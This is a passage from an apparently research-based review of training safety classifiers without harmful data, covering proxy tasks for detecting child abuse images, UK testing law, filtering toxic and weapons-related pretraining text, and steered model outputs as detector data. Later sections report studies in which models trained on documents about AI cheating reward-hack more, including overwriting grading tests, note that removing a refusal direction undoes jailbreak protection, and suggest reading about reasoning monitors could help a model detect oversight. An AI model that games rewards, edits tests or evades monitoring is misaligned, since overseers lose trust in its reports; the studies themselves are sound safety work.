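A classifier could recognise new abuse images, but ordinary training would require a large labelled collection of such images, and labelling them would add to the psychological strain on investigators. A trained model can also retain traces of its training images, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct them, so a developer who shared a detector might also be sharing abuse images. Coelho and colleagues note that even models trained with privacy-preserving methods can reveal general statistics about the images.

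The UK's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files found in police investigations. Coelho and colleagues, citing a government document from 2021, report that the government prohibits training models on it, even if the police handle the data. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the database only as a tool for matching, which lets border officers check a phone for known files in about 15 seconds. It does not mention training, so it is unclear whether the prohibition still applies.

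### Training on an isolated server

Researchers at NASK, a Polish research institute, did train on real material without seeing it. Their study, *Detecting sexually explicit content*, used images that the public had reported to Dyżurnet, the institute's team for illegal online content. Dyżurnet's experts labelled the images and kept them on an isolated server. The researchers ran their programs there remotely and received only overall results. They could not look at the illegal images a model misclassified, and had to assume that some labels were wrong.

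Their classifier determines only whether an image is sexually explicit. The planned system would use a separate model to estimate the ages of the people in the image. The researchers trained several versions of the classifier on one part of a collection of 7,688 fully labelled images and tested them on another. They first trained some versions on other images, a step called pretraining.

| Training data | Accuracy on the reported images |
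|---|---|
| Reported images only | 89.57% |
| Pretraining on ordinary photographs and less fully labelled reports | 90.18% |
| Pretraining on ordinary photographs and adult pornography | 87.45% |
| Pretraining on all three | 90.17% |
| Ordinary photographs and adult pornography only | 70.99% |

The last row shows the version trained only on legal images. About 64% of the test images were explicit, so a program that called every image explicit would have scored 64%. Training on legal images improved on that score by only 7 percentage points, while training on reported images improved on it by about 26.

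Part of this difference may come from definitions. The adult pornography consisted of frames cut from videos, and some made sense only as part of a sequence. The version trained on reported images also had an advantage because the test images came from the same source. Still, training on related legal images does not always help. Pretraining on adult pornography and ordinary photographs slightly reduced accuracy even when the model was later trained on the reported images.

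Ordinary photographs were more clearly helpful. The first version, trained only on reports, sometimes flagged pictures of people eating and close-ups of hands. Pretraining on a larger set of everyday pictures removed these false alarms.

### What makes a task a proxy

Researchers had been using substitute tasks for years before Coelho and colleagues named them "proxy tasks". They define a proxy task as a legal task related to recognising abuse images, combined with the restrictions of real police work. The related task might be detecting nudity, estimating age or recognising a room. The restrictions include having few labelled examples, old computers, badly lit pictures and a large distribution shift between public photographs and seized ones. A model that needs thousands of labelled images and expensive hardware may score well on public data but be useless to a police unit.

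The earliest detectors looked for bare skin, but they easily confused abuse images with legal pornography. Later systems added age estimation. Training an age estimator requires photographs of children, which researchers have often gathered from existing public datasets. A UNICEF report strongly advises against collecting such pictures online without proper consent. Training on a substitute task can therefore avoid illegal images but still use children's pictures in ways that they and their families never agreed to.

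Coelho and colleagues recommend starting with the police, who know which features of an image help them recognise abuse. Researchers then define a related task with public data, compare existing methods on it and develop better ones. The process uses real abuse images only at the end, when the police test the finished model on them. The results help the researchers choose the next task.

### Recognising the room

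Coelho and colleagues chose indoor scenes for their own example because offenders seldom take abuse images in public places. Investigators had also said in interviews that the surroundings and objects in a picture can help them judge it.

The researchers started with a model that had learned from a large public image collection. They trained it further on 268 types of scene, none of which appeared in the later tests. The model learned to turn each picture x into a list of numbers, f(x), so that pictures of the same type of scene have similar lists. To add a new type, the user supplies five labelled pictures, x₁ to x₅, and the system averages their lists:

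c = [f(x₁) + … + f(x₅)] / 5.

It then gives a new picture the label whose average is most similar to the picture's own list. The five examples serve only for comparison and do not change the model's weights, so the police can use real images without leaving traces of them in the model.

The model identified the type of room correctly 73.5% of the time in public photographs covering eight types, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. An officer of the Brazilian Federal Police then labelled the rooms in 374 pictures from an internal collection, which included abuse images, adult pornography and other pictures. These pictures covered six of the eight types, and the model was right 63.4% of the time.

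For the second test, the five examples of each room also came from the police collection. When the researchers used public photographs as examples instead, balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was only 43.4%. The two figures are different measures, but the gap suggests that a few examples from the police collection helped a great deal. Officers had said that the public photographs often showed bedrooms as they look in magazines.

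To test whether learning to recognise scenes helps a model detect abuse images, the researchers gave the same model five abuse images and five other images for comparison. They used RCPD, a benchmark of 2,138 pictures that the Brazilian Federal Police hold. The model's accuracy was 65.4%. A later comparison, *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model caught 91.0% of the abuse images (its recall) and that 60.6% of the images it flagged were abuse images (its precision).

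The high recall came with many false positives. Each test round had equal numbers of abuse images and other images, so these figures imply that the model also flagged about 60% of the others. On the police's larger internal collection, its balanced accuracy at separating confirmed or suspected abuse images from the rest was 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Coelho and colleagues see the room as one clue to combine with others.

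### Combining several proxy tasks

Ernesto and colleagues combined seven ready-made models. Two covered scenes, one of them from the earlier study, and the others covered nudity, objects, body pose, age and perceived gender, and skin tone. Together the models described each picture with 7,041 numbers, which the researchers compressed to 753. If a picture showed several people, they used the age features of whoever looked youngest, because one child is enough to make a sexual image illegal.

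A small classifier called XGBoost then learned to separate abuse images from the rest using these numbers. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike the scene classifier, it learned from hundreds of real abuse images, though it received only the numbers computed from them.

The table compares results on RCPD. The first two methods come from earlier research and did not learn from abuse images. DINO is a general-purpose image model that Ernesto and colleagues tried in place of the seven proxies.

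| Method | Use of real abuse images | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detector | None | 57.4% | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| Pornography and age models | None | 79.8% | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| Scene model | Five for comparison | 65.4% | 91.0% | 60.6% |
| DINO with XGBoost | Hundreds for training | 87.0% | 85.5% | 83.3% |
| Seven proxy models with XGBoost | Hundreds for training | 90.0% | 87.5% | 88.6% |

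The last two accuracy figures are balanced accuracies from cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set. The other methods were tested differently, so small gaps between rows mean little.

The researchers also set aside a fifth of the pictures for a final test. The best combination of proxies reached a balanced accuracy of 87.0% on these, against 86.1% for DINO. The 91.9% in their abstract is the highest validation score among all the combinations they tried. The highest of many scores tends to be partly luck, so the final test result is a better guide to performance on new pictures.

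On that result, the proxies were hardly more accurate than a general image model. Their main advantage is that an investigator can see which kind of evidence mattered, such as nudity or the scene, because their features are labeled and DINO's are not.

Much of the improvement over the scene model probably came from letting a classifier learn from hundreds of real abuse images. In a separate experiment, XGBoost trained only on the features of Coelho and colleagues' scene model reached 85.7% in validation, compared with the 65.4% that the same model had achieved with five examples of each class. The procedures differ, but both used the same scene model.

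### Why nudity alone scored so well

Without the other proxies, the nudity model's features gave a balanced accuracy of 90.5% in validation. This result reflects the makeup of the benchmark more than the nature of abuse images, because RCPD contains 836 abuse images, 286 images of adult pornography and 1,016 safe pictures, half of which show no people.

Suppose that a detector flags every picture containing nudity, and that none of the safe pictures contain any. It would catch all the abuse images and wrongly flag 286 of the 1,302 others, or 22%. Its balanced accuracy would be

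(100% + 78%) / 2 = 89%,

although it could not tell a child from an adult. On a website where every legal picture was pornographic, the same detector would flag everything and be no better than guessing.

The nudity model's features gave the classifier more information than whether a picture contained nudity. A police officer who studied them found that they also grouped pictures by gender and type of content. Even so, the age and gender features alone scored only 52.1% in the same experiment, which suggests that the system relied much more on nudity than on signs of childhood. The age model needs a visible face, which about 10% of the pictures lack, but that is too few to explain such a low score.

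The officer also noticed that the nudity model placed girls in swimwear close to adult pornography and boys in swimwear further away. A platform that used such a model might flag innocent holiday photographs of girls more often than those of boys. The benchmark counts an image as abuse only if it shows a child of 13 or younger, so good results on it are little evidence of how well a model detects abuse images of older teenagers.

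### Which parts can be shared

The seven proxy models can be shared with other police forces or researchers because their developers trained them for legal tasks. The models learned from public data, which is safer but may still include abuse images, since some public image collections have turned out to contain them.

Only the XGBoost model's parameters depend on features extracted from abuse images. An attacker might recover some of that information, so Ernesto and colleagues restrict access to the model. Another police force could take the shared models and train its own last layer on material it already holds. This makes the method easier to repeat than one that trains a whole network on abuse images, though anyone who wants the full system still needs lawful access to such images.

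A last layer trained without abuse images would remove the risk of leakage. Ernesto and colleagues warn that publishing a complete detector could still be dangerous, because someone might use it to look for abuse images rather than to remove them.

### Testing image generators with a harmless stand-in

Substitutes can also help test a safeguard. Child-safety organisations, including Thorn, recommend removing pictures of children from an image generator's training data if the data also contains adult sexual content. A generator can combine things it has seen separately, so removing only abuse images is not enough. Many companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, have pledged to follow similar recommendations.

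*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, by Creţu and colleagues, tests whether this filtering works. The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children. The best found 94% of them, which would miss millions of such pictures in a collection of billions of images.

They then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. People judged whether the generated images showed the stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The researchers measured protection by the number of attempts a user would need. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

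1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

A filter can thus make success much rarer on each attempt and still provide little protection against somebody who keeps trying.

Creţu and colleagues found that filtering gave limited protection when users could only send requests to a model, and none when they could download and modify it. Filtering also harmed legitimate uses, because the filtered models had more difficulty with related subjects such as playgrounds.

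Because the test used a stand-in, this failure is more informative than a success would have been. If filtering cannot keep a generator from producing a harmless picture of a child, a developer has little reason to trust it to stop a determined offender from producing abuse images. If filtering had blocked the stand-in, the developer still would not know whether it also blocked abuse images, since a generator may produce some combinations of subjects more easily than others.

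### The law on testing with real prompts

Without a substitute task, a developer in the UK could commit a crime by testing an image generator, because creating an abuse image with AI is already illegal there and a test that reveals a weakness could produce one. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the government announced in November 2025 that it would let technology companies and child-safety charities become "authorised testers".

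Later that month Lord Hanson, speaking for the government, presented the necessary amendments in the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Under the amendments, the government may make regulations that give authorised people a defence while they test whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether somebody has built or adapted it to do so. This would help a company that wants to test an image generator, but it would not obviously help one that wants to train a detector on abuse images.

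The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and some provisions took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, describes the testing defence as a power for ministers to let relevant organisations possess generators of abuse images for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. A developer needs both regulations and a specific authorisation before it can rely on the defence, because the Act itself does not authorise any company.

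The need for permission will grow when section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) takes effect. The section will make it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The published text marks it as "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force. There are defences for people investigating or preventing crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. According to the factsheet, the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for creating abuse images, not at developers whose general models offenders misuse.

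In the United States, the definition quoted by Creţu and colleagues covers any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. The definition depends on what an image shows, so it can cover images that a developer generates in a test. Creţu and colleagues add that countries treat fictional depictions differently and that the legal status of some AI-generated images is disputed. A US developer who tests with real prompts therefore takes a legal risk that the stand-in avoids.

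### Ofcom's rules on unseen images

New British rules will increase demand for classifiers that can recognise new abuse images. On 16 November 2026 the government laid before Parliament four amended codes of practice and a new one from Ofcom. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists the new code as covering "proactive technologies" for unknown content. According to the minister's statement, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), Ofcom recommends that relevant services use proactive technology to find previously unidentified abuse images and hash matching to find known ones. The hash matching recommendation extends to pornography sites.

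The rules on unseen images apply only to content that users share publicly on large platforms, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). They would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom also considered requiring automatic fraud detection but dropped the plan because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images.

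Results like those from RCPD cannot justify that confidence. Judging by its balanced accuracy and recall, Ernesto and colleagues' system wrongly flags about 7.5% of images that don't show abuse. If 1 image in 10,000 on a platform showed abuse, then in every million images the system would catch about 88 of the 100 abuse images and wrongly flag about 75,000 others. Its designers intended it to help police sort seized material, where abuse images are far more common. A platform would need a much stricter threshold.

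False alarms could also have serious consequences for users. Martin reports that the rules require platforms to permanently ban adults they find sharing abuse images, with some exceptions, including for victims. A platform would therefore need to verify the images a classifier flags before acting, so somebody would again have to look at them.

Ofcom has a separate power to order a company to use accredited software to look for abuse images, including in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and Martin reported in November that Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. A developer could submit a detector trained entirely on proxy tasks for accreditation, but showing that it meets an accuracy standard would still require a lawful test on real abuse images.

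## Toxic text in pretraining: whether a model must have read harm to recognise it

The law keeps abuse images away from most people who build detectors for them, but developers of language models can choose how much abusive text to leave in the pretraining data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Many developers filter this text because a model that has read fewer insults should write fewer. But filtering may also make the model worse at recognising insults. That would weaken most of the safeguards described so far, including models that read a written policy, because they are built from pretrained models.

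### The first measurements

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4, a public collection of web pages. Perspective API gave each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold. For one version, they instead removed the 8% of documents with the lowest scores.

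To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text and tested it on new ones. To measure output, they gave the models prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The table shows the change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
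| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering reduced the model's toxic output far more than its ability to recognise toxicity. With the strictest filter, recognition declined mostly on DynaHate, a collection of posts designed to be difficult for classifiers. The score on its final round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on an easier test of offensive language fell only from 91.2 to 89.4.

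The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, which could have harmed recognition by itself. But a separate filter for writing quality removed more than half of C4, and recognition rose by 1.8%. The loss therefore seems to depend on which text the filter removes. The researchers trained each model only once, so the smallest differences may be chance. All the models were also given labelled toxic examples before the recognition test, and even the strictest filter must have missed some toxic text. The results show that recognition gets worse when a model has read less toxic text, but they don't show how well a model that had read none could recognise it.

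### Adding text from 4chan

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritise recognising toxic text during pretraining and to reduce toxic output later by other means. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this combination on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained one version only on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which they treated as clean. They trained the others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content, which made up 5% to 25% of the data in steps of 5 percentage points. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, a loss of useful data could not explain the results.

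Models trained on more 4chan text were better at identifying toxic statements in ToxiGen, a test set covering 13 demographic groups, and their general knowledge hardly changed. They also generated more toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data increased, up to 20%, so the researchers tried to remove the toxicity after training by steering. This method finds directions in a model's internal activations that separate toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activations away from toxicity in 30 of the model's attention heads as it generates text. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different parts of a text.

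Li and colleagues explain their results by how separately a model represents toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all other concepts j.

A direction's overlap with the others is 0 if it is at right angles to all of them and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the directions for toxicity and discussion of religion have an overlap of 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the religion direction, which could damage the model's ability to discuss religion. With an overlap of 0.2, they would move only 0.2 units along that direction.

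The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 artificial patterns into four dimensions. When one pattern was rare in the training data, its direction overlapped more with the others' directions. As the researchers added examples of it, the overlap fell towards the average. The evidence from OLMo-1B is less direct. Probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average when trained on activations from the model that had seen 25% 4chan text than on those from the clean model, and more of the attention heads yielded highly accurate probes.

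The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The last column shows the loss on ordinary web text, so a higher figure means steering has done more damage.

| Model and steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
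| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its ordinary language was damaged much less. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations, where the 4chan model with medium steering had about the same toxicity and loss as the clean model with strong steering. The 4chan model reached the lowest toxicity on both tests, but this came with the most damage to its ordinary language.

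The 4chan text also helped when the researchers replaced steering with training on pairs of better and worse answers. Toxicity on ToxiGen was 27.5 with 10% 4chan text and 38.9 without it. The difference was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on instructions, at 37.6 against 39.3. In a test of 200 jailbreak prompts, strong steering reduced successful attacks to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, but this difference could be due to chance.

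As the share of toxic text rose above 10%, recognition continued to improve, but the steered models became more toxic again. These models are very small by current standards, so the best share for a large model could be quite different. Li and colleagues say that developers should find it by experiment. If a developer releases the model openly, users can switch off the steering, and the unsteered 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one.

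### Reading harmful words without learning to write them

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to avoid this problem during training. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict each token and also uses it as context for predicting later tokens. Their method, SLUNG, keeps risky tokens as context but doesn't reward the model for predicting them.

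A classifier first marks each token x_i as risky (l_i = 1) or not (l_i = 0). The loss is then

L = −Σ [l_i × f(x_i) + (1 − l_i) × log p(x_i | earlier tokens)], summed over the document.

In the masked version of SLUNG, f is 0, so risky tokens add nothing to the loss. In the unlikelihood version, f(x_i) = log(1 − p(x_i | earlier tokens)), which penalises the model for assigning probability to a risky token. Suppose a document reports that a user posted a slur and that moderators then banned the user. Masking never trains the model to predict the slur. But the slur helps the model predict the ban, so training still encourages it to learn what kind of word the slur is.

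Wang and colleagues repeated the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's training, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They then fitted probes to the models and measured how well the probes separated toxic from harmless online comments. Probes on models trained with either version of SLUNG did this better than probes on models trained in the ordinary way on the same documents, and the SLUNG models wrote much less toxic text. Both advantages remained after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions.

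Another model learned only from the harmless sentences in those Reddit documents, and it did not get better at recognising harm. This suggests that the toxic sentences themselves matter. The 4chan study lacked this comparison, so some of the benefit it found could have come from reading forum posts of any kind.

In a second experiment, the researchers taught models facts about invented authors and marked their names as risky. The masked model used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. It still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training. SLUNG can therefore keep particular words out of a model's answers while the model learns the facts around them.

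That is useful for slurs, where the word itself causes much of the harm. It is less reassuring for a weapons recipe, because a developer would have to mask every dangerous detail, and the model might still store some of the content in a form that later fine-tuning could bring out. Wang and colleagues left resistance to jailbreaks for future work. SLUNG also needs a classifier to find the risky tokens, so someone must have taught that classifier to recognise harm.

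### Removing dangerous biology

For technical knowledge, removing the text has worked much better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out biology that could help somebody make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

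The researchers tested the models with questions on related but less dangerous biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general knowledge or common sense.

The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Still, an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. The researchers think the main obstacle would be obtaining good enough data, since the collection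 they used, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They answered questions about a relevant paper well when the prompt included its abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore help an attacker, although the attacker could also have searched directly.

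This weakness may help classifiers. A classifier is always given the suspicious text, so it may be able to judge a recipe that it could not have written. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether the models had or could use the biological knowledge, but did not test whether they could recognise a passage as dangerous.

The researchers also tried adding documents with false biology to the training data. This was not convincingly better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous biology questions. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. If so, recipes with false details might still teach an output classifier much of what it needs, which was the open question about Anthropic's training data.

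The filter still depended on hazardous material. A language model compiled the blocklist from 24,453 documents about the relevant biology, and the classifier learned partly from expert-labelled documents. A developer can keep this text out of the main model, but someone has to collect it to build the filter.

### Why insults and recipes may differ

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxicity and other harm. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt full of harmful examples could still make them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensities (tendencies such as writing abuse or trying to comply with a harmful request).

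A propensity needs little specific information. A model can assemble an insult from common words and ordinary facts about people, so removing the worst forum posts leaves most of what it needs in the data. A laboratory method, however, depends on precise details that appear in few documents, and a model cannot easily reconstruct them from the remaining data if a filter removes those documents.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiments differ in more than their subject. The toxicity studies used smaller models and measured recognition, while the biology study mainly measured factual knowledge. A fairer comparison would filter both kinds of text from one model's training data and then test whether the model could recognise and produce each kind. The boundary may also move as models improve, because a more capable model could work out some missing details from general science.

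### Keeping harmful documents and adding comments

A developer can also leave harmful documents in the data and show the model how to respond to them. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, did this with a 500-billion-token collection. A classifier found the harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, and the researchers added an equal amount of harmless text. Another language model read part of each document along with a constitution, then wrote a first-person comment showing how the assistant should think about the text. The researchers inserted these comments, which averaged 53 tokens, into the documents.

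The researchers compared models trained on these comments with an ordinary model and with one that was never trained to predict the harmful documents. All received the same later training as assistants. The models trained on comments resisted jailbreaks better. Those trained on them throughout pretraining also followed the constitution more closely and chose the harmful option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. On these dilemmas, they improved on the ordinary model by about 2 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and 18 points at 3 billion, though the larger models were also trained on five times as much text.

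In tests on the smaller models, comments on only harmful or only harmless documents worked less well than comments on both. A model trained on the comments but not on the harmful documents, a method that resembles masked SLUNG, followed the constitution little better than the ordinary model. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' success, although they measured how well a model recognised toxic comments rather than what the assistant chose to do.

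Anyone with access to the model's internals could easily remove the new protection against jailbreaks. When the researchers deleted the activation direction associated with refusal, every model became vulnerable, and those trained on comments lost the most protection. This may be because they had a sharper representation of harm, which gave the attack a clearer target. The 4chan models could be vulnerable in a similar way, because an attacker could add the toxicity direction that a developer subtracts.

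### Documents that describe misbehaving AI

Pretraining data also contains many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, from science fiction to safety research. These might help a model recognise such behaviour, but they might also teach it that this is how an AI behaves.

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, instead of doing what the user wanted. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one stating that Claude always hacks its rewards and the other that it never does. Neither set contained a demonstration of reward hacking. They then trained several pretrained models on one set or the other.

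In the largest model, documents saying that Claude cheats raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents saying that it doesn't cheat lowered the rate to 3.5%. In another model, based on Claude Haiku, the first set of documents raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. In one of the other models, the first set did not increase cheating. The most serious form of reward hacking, overwriting the tests that grade a program, remained very rare. The Haiku-based model attempted it in 0.09% of cases after the first set of documents, compared with 0.02% without them.

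More realistic training as an assistant removed the increase in test overwriting and nearly all of the increase in deception, though some milder effects remained. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and see no immediate danger. They concentrated up to 150 million tokens of these documents at the end of pretraining, which probably gave them much more influence than similar text scattered across the web would have.

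In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying the text from the start of pretraining. One was trained on unfiltered text, and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% of generated documents about AI systems facing a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations, divided into two groups. The generated documents covered situations like those in the first group but were not written for the second.

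| Pretraining data | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on extra documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not carry over to the other situations. After assistant training, the model trained on them even made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as in the 4chan study, that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target. But timing matters, because some models trained on such documents only near the end of pretraining still behaved worse after assistant training.

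Good examples worked much better than filtering. Many of them describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model still learns what the harmful action is. After assistant training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model, but its average score on seven tests of general ability was about 4 percentage points lower.

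Each test question had only two possible answers, and the researchers trained each model once. The second group of questions covered much the same risks as the documents, so the benefit may weaken in less similar tests, as it did in OpenAI's research on such training. The good examples also did not prevent the broader misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

Hu and colleagues' results prompted a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, which argues that publishing descriptions of how AI could cause harm may make AI systems more likely to act that way. The later results weaken the case for general secrecy, because adding good examples reduced bad choices far more than removing discussion of AI did, and it left published research available to people who work on safety. Secrecy could make more sense for specific technical details.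 Tice and colleagues give the example of methods for monitoring a model's reasoning, since reading about them could help a model work out when it is being watched. Such details are closer to the precise knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues managed to filter out.

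## Replacing real violations with steered model outputs: a controlled comparison

Li and colleagues used steering to push their models away from toxic text. Steering can also push an ordinary model towards it, giving developers another way to produce harmful examples for training a detector. Deshpande and colleagues tested how well such text can replace the original violations in a training set. Every detector they trained on steered text did worse than one trained on the original violations. Most also did worse than one trained on text that the same model wrote when told to misbehave.

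### How steering produces a violation

Steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers with which its layers represent each token. To find the direction of a violation such as toxicity, researchers collect N pairs of texts, each with a violating text x⁺ and a compliant text x⁻. They then average the differences between the activations h that the two texts produce:

v = (1/N) × Σ [h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻)], summed over the pairs.

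While the model writes, they add this steering vector to its activations at each step:

h → h + λv,

where λ sets the strength. Suppose that one of the numbers averages 0.8 on violating texts and 0.3 on compliant ones. The vector then has 0.5 in that position, and steering with λ = 0.6 adds 0.3 to that number before each new token. A negative λ pushes the model away from the violation.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) describes this version of the method, which uses hundreds of varied pairs because a vector calculated from a single pair also captures accidental differences between the two texts.

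### Steered, prompted and original examples

Deshpande and colleagues studied four kinds of violation: hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts), sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), unfaithfulness (contradicting a supplied document or adding claims it does not support), and toxicity.

For each violation, the researchers kept the compliant half of the training data and replaced the violating half with either steered or prompted text from OLMo-2-7B, an open model. To get steered text, they gave the model an ordinary request and used the vector to cause the violation. To get prompted text, they told the model to misbehave, using instructions they had refined over four to six rounds. They then trained the same type of detector on each version of the data and tested each detector on original, unsteered data.

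The main experiment combined four ways of calculating the vector with seven strengths, giving 28 steered runs for each violation. The table shows AUROC on the test data.

| Violation | Original examples | Prompted text | Best steered text | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
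| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered text beat prompting on three of the four violations, but only 29 of the 112 runs beat it. Steering a single layer instead of all of them beat prompting in 12 of 24 additional runs. This raises the total to 41 of 136, but the additional runs covered only unfaithfulness, where steering already worked best.

The "best" column also somewhat overstates what a developer could expect, because it reports the highest of 28 test scores, and a developer has to choose a setting before seeing the test results. For hallucination, the run with the highest validation score scored 0.988 on the test, slightly below prompting. The advantage on unfaithfulness is much more convincing, since steering closed about half the gap between prompted and original examples.

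Prompting might have done better under other conditions. The instructions for sycophancy limited answers to two sentences, so the detector may have learned to detect short answers. The researchers also prompted an ordinary model, while Anthropic used a helpful-only model to generate its training data.

The original examples had an advantage too, because they came from the same datasets as the test. Real violations from a different service might have performed worse. In both generated versions, OLMo wrote all the violating texts and none of the compliant ones, so a detector could reduce its training loss by recognising OLMo's style. Having OLMo write the compliant texts as well would remove that shortcut.

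The toxicity result needs particular care because the researchers counted a text as toxic if its score was in the top 40% of the dataset, and as compliant if it was in the bottom 40%. Some of the "toxic" test items may therefore have been fairly mild, and a model steered towards obvious abuse would be a poor source of examples like them.

### Why stronger steering made worse training data

Stronger steering generally made the violation clearer but the text less coherent and less varied. Deshpande and colleagues measured variety by how much a set of answers could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. With stronger steering, the answers became more repetitive in seven of the eight combinations of violation and model size.

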